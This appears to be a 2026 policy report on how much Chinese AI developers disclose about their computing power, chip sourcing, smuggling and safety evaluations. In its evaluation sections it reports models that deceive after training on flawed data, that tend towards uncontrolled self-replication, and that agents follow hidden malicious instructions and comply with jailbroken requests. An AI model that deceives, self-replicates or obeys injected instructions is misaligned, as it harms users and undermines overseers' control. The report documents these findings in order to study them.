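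In 2021, Chinese scientists published a paper about a simulation they had run on a new Sunway supercomputer with about 42 million processor cores. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The machine had performed more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it was probably a candidate for first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, although the ranking requires higher precision than the simulation used. Its operators did not submit it. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, has said that specialists know such machines exist in China.

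US sanctions are one likely cause. In April 2021, the US government put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, saying that they helped build machines for the Chinese military. A record score would have shown Washington how well Chinese-made processors performed despite earlier restrictions, and might have led to further restrictions. But state centres ran these machines, and some did military work, so secrecy rules could have had the same effect.

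The prize-winning paper gave the number of cores and the speed, which is evidence against a complete ban on disclosure. The operators seem to have cared more about avoiding an official score that others could compare than about hiding the machine's existence.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

DeepSeek published unusually full figures for V3, a model it released in December 2024. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but outsiders can work out a lot from them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

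Researchers commonly assume that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these process the token, and the other four work out how the parameter should change. This gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip made for China under earlier US rules. That is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged roughly 330 trillion operations a second. An H800 can theoretically perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. The average is about a third of the 16-bit maximum and a sixth of the 8-bit maximum, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips.

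The two figures support each other, although they don't cover exactly the same work. The 14.8 trillion tokens were used in pre-training, the main stage of training, which took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to help the model handle longer texts and 5,000 for later adjustments. Its cluster had 2,048 H800s, so pre-training took about 54 days.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) says the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. If V3's final run was a fifth of the total, the whole project took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

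The V3 figures also leave out how many chips DeepSeek owned, when and from whom it got them, and how many it used to serve customers. The size of one cluster is therefore not enough to work out how many models the company could train at once.

An apparent leak in July 2026 filled part of this gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours during the company's first fundraising round, and a purported transcript later spread online. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang attributed China's lag behind the United States to computing resources, but that neither he nor the company had confirmed the record was authentic. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek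 CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* puts DeepSeek's total compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from a minor technology website and an unverified transcript.

DeepSeek's reaction suggests a commercial reason for keeping such figures private. The company suspended its next fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). If the transcript is genuine, Liang was willing to discuss compute with people who might pay for more of it, but did not want competitors and the public to hear.

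### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek was less open about the hardware for V4, which it released in preview in April 2026. The larger version uses 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3. But the V4 report lacks the section on compute clusters that the V3 report had, and its account of pre-training gives no chip-hours.

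The missing chip-hours could have revealed what kind of chip DeepSeek used. If the company had reported 3 million, each chip would have averaged about 900 trillion operations a second, nearly three times the average for the H800s used to train V3, and readers would have suspected a newer chip.

DeepSeek said it had tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say Reuters reported that V4 was partly trained on Huawei chips. They think 16,000 Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of the later training, but they found no proof that Huawei chips were used for pre-training.

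Moonshot AI has disclosed less about Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but Moonshot has not said how many tokens it trained on. If it trained on 35 trillion, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵. Training on 20 trillion tokens would give 1.2 × 10²⁵, and 50 trillion would give 3.1 × 10²⁵. K3 is among China's strongest models, but all of these figures are well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order, so a compute threshold may miss models that matter for safety.

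For Alibaba's Qwen models of 2026, no chip count or training time seems to be public.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, was more open. It disclosed that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but it did not name the chip or give the length of the training run or the failure rate. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham narrowed down the options using Meituan's statement that each chip had less memory than an H800. This ruled out Huawei's newer chips and suggested the older Ascend 910B or something similar.

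| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Chips disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No count |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Not disclosed | 2.2 × 10²⁵, assuming 35 trillion tokens | No count |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion on average | More than 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | More than 50,000 Chinese-made chips |

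In November 2026, new evidence emerged from Chinese AI models' parameters. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of the pattern remain in the finished parameters, so outsiders can look for them in open-weight models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for the chips and starting numbers that would reproduce these traces. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 matched Blackwell, an Nvidia chip generation that needs a US licence for export to China. The newest readable Qwen models matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

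The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, so the identification is strong. But it shows which chips created the starting numbers, and only suggests that the same chips were used for training. It cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Epoch AI notes that current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres. The Wall Street Journal has reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

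Export controls explain better than secrecy law why some companies named their hardware and others did not, since secrecy law applies to Meituan, DeepSeek and Moonshot alike. DeepSeek and Moonshot named their chips when they used H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Meituan used Chinese chips, so it had no reason to worry about US controls on American ones. The companies gave no chip count for the models that match Blackwell.

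This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from only a few companies, and competition and official attention also increased between 2024 and 2026. Meituan may also have wanted credit for using Chinese chips. A Chinese engineer at a dialogue could discuss the published analysis of the weights, but confirming or denying its conclusion would reveal something the company had not disclosed.

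### How outsiders estimate China's total

Analysts usually express total computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5.

The unit can be misleading, because chips also differ in memory and in how well they work together. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and runs trained models about three times as fast. They estimate that the GB300's advantage is eight to ten times for training the most advanced models. Two countries with equal totals in this unit could therefore have very different abilities to train new models.

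The broadest estimates combine **chip sales and customs records** with estimates of Chinese production. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States, according to summaries in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's separate database of AI chip ownership leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, so those figures understate the total.

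Trade records can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs data can differ for innocent reasons.

**Smuggling cases** are the basis of Epoch AI's most detailed estimate, from April 2026. The chips reported in indictments and news investigations added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Another case concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspectors could account for only about 86,000 of them.

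The analysts then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. They assumed that detected cases probably made up between 10% and 80% of the total, with a central figure of 25%. This assumption matters most because total smuggling would be ten times the detected amount at 10%, but only 1.25 times at 80%.

As a check, the analysts made a second estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are not fully independent because some cases may appear in both.

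These figures imply that China had almost 1.9 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The 300,000 in known smuggling cases equalled about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself, so that compute came to about 1.2 million. The estimated 660,000 smuggled makes up the rest. The low and high smuggling estimates give totals of about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, but the true range is wider because the 1.2 million is also uncertain.

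**Tenders and other public documents** show what builders plan to install, but do not prove that the equipment arrived. In 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts.

**Satellite images** can show when a data centre starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers looked blurred, suggesting that they were moving. For another building, they also noted cars parked outside. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, then used the power estimate to work out the number of chips. By August 2026, they put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity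 of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Images do not show which chips are inside a building, so Epoch AI assumed two types of Huawei chip, based partly on company disclosures and on which chips were available. If Huawei had installed a more efficient type, the same power would support more computation. The method also works poorly for chips spread across many small or shared buildings, and many smuggled chips may be housed this way.

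| Subject | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled compute through 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Smuggled compute through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Center for a New American Security | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | Epoch AI | 81,000 H100-equivalents | None given |

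The three smuggling estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used part of the center's method.

Outsiders can estimate China's total to within a factor of about two, enough to conclude that it has far less compute than the United States. China's own chip production is unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and, based on memory supplies, estimates a share of around 1% through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory. But an agreement to limit training runs would require knowing how much compute each developer has, and one unreported cluster of a few thousand chips could train a model like V4 without noticeably changing the national estimate.

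### New chip rules and the Senate hearing

The United States loosened its chip export rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The US Treasury takes 25% of the revenue, according to WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Critics argue that this charge violates US export law.

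The change could greatly increase China's compute. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips would exceed the total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents implied for the end of 2025.

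The two governments' demands conflict. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers may use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly outside it. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market and left that market out of its revenue forecast. As a result, Chinese developers who want American chips at home still have a reason to buy smuggled ones.

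Evidence of smuggling grew in late 2026. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, among its most powerful products, turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had not previously acknowledged that the company's advanced AI chips were being smuggled into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

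Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records senators from both parties questioning Huang about smuggling. Huang's admission that Nvidia chips had been smuggled is credible because it goes against the company's interests, but he gave no total that could narrow the estimates. He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was investigating and that Congress was considering further controls.

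The investigation makes compute harder to discuss in safety talks. If a Chinese engineer mentioned a Blackwell cluster, even to explain how a safety test worked, American participants might tell officials who are looking for smuggled chips. A promise not to name the speaker would offer little protection, because only a few Chinese companies train models at that scale.

If licensed H200s reach Chinese developers in large numbers, what those developers publish will help show why they have been silent about their computing power. A developer with lawfully imported chips could publish its cluster size, as DeepSeek did in 2024, without exposing a supplier to prosecution. If developers still published nothing, competition or Chinese secrecy law would become the more likely explanation.

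## What Chinese developers and institutes publish about safety evaluations

Chinese research institutes have published detailed evaluations of frontier models, including tests of hacking and deception. Most Chinese companies that build such models have published much less, although the same secrecy laws apply to both.

Readers of these evaluations need to know whether a test measures refusals or capabilities. A refusal test checks whether a model declines a harmful request, such as one for malware, while a capability test checks whether it could write the malware if it didn't refuse. For open-weight models, a good refusal score offers little reassurance, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

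### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

The most detailed Chinese results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2026, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released version 2.0 of their framework for managing frontier risks. The framework's "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, while its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with standard precautions.

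Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, adapted the framework to open-weight models in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging four factors together: what a model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society can withstand the harm. A model whose hacking ability is tolerable on a company's monitored service may therefore be too dangerous to offer as a download. Because the paper doesn't set a separate test for each factor, two developers could put the same model in different zones.

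Shanghai AI Lab published its first results under version 1.0 of its framework in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

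A second round followed in February 2026. In version 1.5 of the same report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, eight from Chinese developers and five from American ones. These included models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek.

To test the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the researchers gave AI agents hacking puzzles in an isolated computer environment. The agents quickly solved easy and moderately hard puzzles, but they failed puzzles that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The researchers also expanded a test of fully autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments.

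In their deception experiment, they mixed flawed examples into a model's training data. Even when only 1–5% of the data was flawed, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects too. A small lapse in checking data could have the same effect on other developers' models.

The 2026 round did not repeat the 2025 biological and chemical tests, so there are no comparable results for the 13 newer models. Those tests covered hazardous knowledge and the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures.

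The laboratory has also published unfavourable findings outside these reports. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), the laboratory's researchers put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a surge in users or a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

### Other institutes and Concordia AI

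*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is another published set of frontier risk tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

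Universities also publish sensitive results. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and three Chinese universities tested AI models that design proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Their attacks got past the safety filters up to 70% of the time.

Concordia AI's first risk monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The group's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent verification.

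More recent editions reported worse trends, according to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports are surveys of research and policy, not safety tests. The 2024 edition counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety, up from six a month in the previous period. It identified 11 leading research groups, most at universities. A new edition came out in July 2026.

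### What the companies publish

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint that had no section on safety tests. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which included them. In it, Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service.

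DeepSeek's researchers also described two weaknesses in R1. Users could trick it into giving dangerous answers, and its reasoning ability made those answers more practical to carry out. Further training could also remove its protections. The paper did not measure how much R1 could help someone make a biological weapon.

Other Chinese developers' reports from mid-2025 had similar gaps. Moonshot used automated attacks to test whether Kimi K2 would give harmful answers. Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activities. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 had no safety evaluation section.

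OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is a fair comparison because it was also an open-weight model. OpenAI tested its biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and its ability to do AI research. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also retrained it for biological and cyber misuse. Even after this retraining, it was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

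| Published test | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety or refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological and chemical capabilities | Yes | Refusals only | No | No |
| Cyberattack capabilities | Yes | Refusals only | No | No |
| Autonomous AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capabilities after retraining for misuse | Yes | No | No | No |

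OpenAI's tests were typical of those run by large American developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists the same main subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some members also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it.

Many American developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a test reveals a dangerous capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found no public framework for three developers. These were almost certainly DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, since the five American companies in the comparison all had one.

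American reports have weaknesses too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised companies' evaluations for covering too few risks, having weak validity and relying on external reviews that were far from independent. According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta deliberately withheld some details of its risk thresholds. The table therefore shows which subjects developers reported on, but gives little information about how well they tested them.

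The same index found that Zhipu had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. The company went further with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the danger of misuse, it first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe these steps but give no scores from the evaluations.

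Other developers have reported specific safety measures. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming their training rewards, and steps to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi in cyberattacks. These measures are useful, but they are hard to judge without knowing how large the dangers were.

Developers still rarely published risk assessments before release in 2026. In an October article about Chinese developers, SecurityLab reported that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. This count overstates the problem if it includes minor updates and small models, which hardly need an assessment.

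### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Foreigners can test an open-weight model without any disclosure from China, and often more thoroughly than a closed one. Tse and colleagues explain that testing a model with ordinary questions shows only the minimum it can do, and that retraining it for misuse gives a better idea of the worst case.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared several DeepSeek and American models in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents based on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

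In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, six days after Moonshot promoted the model at a Shanghai conference. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one test, ExploitBench, gave the model a known software flaw and measured whether it could build a complete working attack.

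Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. The American models were unnamed, so readers cannot tell which ones K3 was compared with.

This result does not show that all Chinese models are weak at hacking. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) described Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Finding a flaw and building an attack are different skills, and the two models came from different companies.

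Foreign researchers have also filled part of the gap on biology. A Chinese translation of the Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026), published on the business site Huxiu, says R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. R1 was an old model by then, and the score does not show that it could guide someone through real laboratory work. Still, Chinese scientists can now discuss a Chinese model's published virology score without revealing company information.

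### What outsiders cannot test

Foreign testers cannot examine unreleased models. A developer may know for months that its next model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, while foreign testers have only the previous model. By the time they can test the new weights, criminals can download them too. Zhipu reduced this problem with its staged release of GLM-5.3, which gave selected partners time to examine the model before its wider release.

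**Internal incidents** leave little trace in a model's weights. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 cannot tell from it whether an earlier version escaped a test environment or whether company data was stolen. Outsiders have trouble learning about such incidents in other countries too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, assessed 24 countries using public information. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

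Testers can also learn little about training methods from a model's weights. They may find that a model deceives people without being able to tell whether the cause was bad data, a badly designed reward or something else. Liu and colleagues could link deception to flawed data because they controlled the training.

Safeguards on hosted services are software separate from the model. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported better safety results with its filters than without them, but the downloadable model does not include those filters. Outsiders can send questions to the hosted service, but they cannot see how the company detects repeated misuse or responds to it. They can access closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, only through a hosted service.

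### Why companies report so little

Chinese regulators have mainly asked developers to test for other risks. China's first national standards on generative AI security, which took effect in November 2025, list 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports that an early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but that the draft and final standards did not.

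The standards are officially voluntary, but companies have to submit test material to regulators when they register a service. A company with a small safety team will therefore work on the 31 risks first. This explains why developers have tests for harmful content but few published results on biological weapons. Regulators receive the material privately, so this does not explain why developers publish so little of their testing.

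No Chinese law appears to require developers to publish dangerous-capability tests. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI article that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no binding duties for developers. A September 2025 standard calls for companies to report significant incidents to regulators, but not to the public. In *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek noted that China's rules exempt AI research and the open release of models. They urged developers of frontier systems to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety.

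The lack of a legal duty is only part of the explanation, because American companies published their 2025 tests without a federal law requiring it. They had made public promises and faced questions from customers, researchers and journalists. Chinese companies may respond to similar pressure. When *Nature*'s reviewers asked DeepSeek for clarification on subjects including safety, the company provided it, although the model and the secrecy laws had not changed since January 2025.

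Limited testing capacity explains the lack of biology tests better than the lack of hacking tests. To measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, a developer needs biologists, volunteers and a secure laboratory. Even Shanghai AI Laboratory left biology out of its second round. Running a public hacking test takes far fewer resources, and a company that can train a frontier model can afford it.

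Companies also have commercial reasons to be cautious about publishing safety results. A weak refusal score could put off customers, and a high hacking score could attract the attention of the US government. *Red Lines* recommended that the US Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. A developer that published alarming results would supply evidence for such an assessment. Zhipu's openness suggests that this risk does not always stop companies from publishing, though Zhipu may have seen a benefit in appearing responsible.

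Secrecy law is a weak explanation for the lack of tests on released models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, so it probably has more secrecy duties than a private start-up, yet it has published results on hacking, deception and self-replication. Zhang Min, a dean at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, led a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from models. An official of the Xi'an secrecy bureau published an essay in March 2025 on how AI makes cyberattacks easier.

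Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models in its 2026 round that outsiders could already use, so a foreign laboratory could have obtained most of the findings itself. The Shanghai reports are therefore poor evidence that a company could safely publish results from the same tests of an unreleased model, because that model's hacking score could legally count as intelligence.

Differences between the companies are also evidence that secrecy law is not the main cause. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all private developers of open-weight models, but Zhipu has shared more about its risk assessments. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University and has worked with Concordia AI, so its staff may be more used to publishing such work.

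Regulators' priorities changed in 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a national standards working group, and at its first meeting in March he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). In September, the national cybersecurity standards committee released a new AI safety framework, which recommends that developers of open models and the communities that use them strengthen their rules on disclosing risks. Companies now have more reason to test for frontier risks, but the framework does not require them to publish the results.

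RANE, citing Reuters, reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions that might cover both open-weight and closed models. The officials had also discussed making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to leak proprietary AI model technology, according to the report. By late October, China had introduced new AI export controls, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". If officials also adopt the offence, its wording will matter to an engineer who wants to warn a foreign laboratory about a failed safety test, because explaining the failure may require explaining how the model works.

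## Scientific assessments and joint safety research

Chinese scientists who are not allowed to discuss an unreleased model can still work on AI safety with foreign colleagues. They review published evidence for international assessments, sign joint statements with them and co-author papers. In principle, neither reviewing evidence nor signing a statement requires non-public information. Joint research projects vary much more, since some need only a downloaded model and others need access to a data centre.

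### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The result was the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

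China nominates one member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's membership list of July 2025 names Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the 2026 edition of the report also credits him. The American nominee on the 2025 list was a Commerce Department lawyer, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among the nominating countries. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua serve as senior advisers and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of the writers, all as experts rather than national nominees.

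None of these roles involves handing over data. Panel members give technical feedback on a draft, and the writers decide what to do with it. The report summarises existing research and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. A Chinese nominee who comments on a publicly available paper therefore takes little legal risk and does not have to defend the final text as China's position.

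Some risk remains if a reviewer has seen unpublished results that contradict the draft, because correcting the error would disclose them.

Relying on published evidence leaves gaps for every country. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

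American companies had a way to correct the report's statements about them. The 2026 edition lists 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none is Chinese. The list does not show whether Chinese companies declined or were never invited.

The report's section on risk management practices, which covers both evaluations and incident reporting, discusses only three Chinese documents: the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024, a 2025 update of those commitments, and the second version of China's national AI safety governance framework. All three are promises or guidance rather than test results or incident records. Neither of the two incident databases that the section cites is Chinese.

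A table in the same section compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers that signed the international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Nine are American, and the others come from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu also signed the commitments, and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in 2025, but none of the three appears in the table.

This count covers only one section. The whole report has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the chapters on particular risks may draw on more Chinese research. The low number also isn't good evidence that secrecy law had an effect. For example, the section doesn't discuss the test results that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, although its writers were free to use them.

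### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has its own body for assessing AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly (2025) told the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 members, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. Members serve three-year terms ending in February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

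According to Fudan University, the two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, and Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. The selection rules do not show whether Beijing nominated them.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres said they would be independent of any government, company or institution (CGTN, 2026). They must also declare financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. These rules are meant to stop a government or employer from directing a member's work, but they do not protect members from secrecy law at home. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law applies to people whatever capacity they act in.

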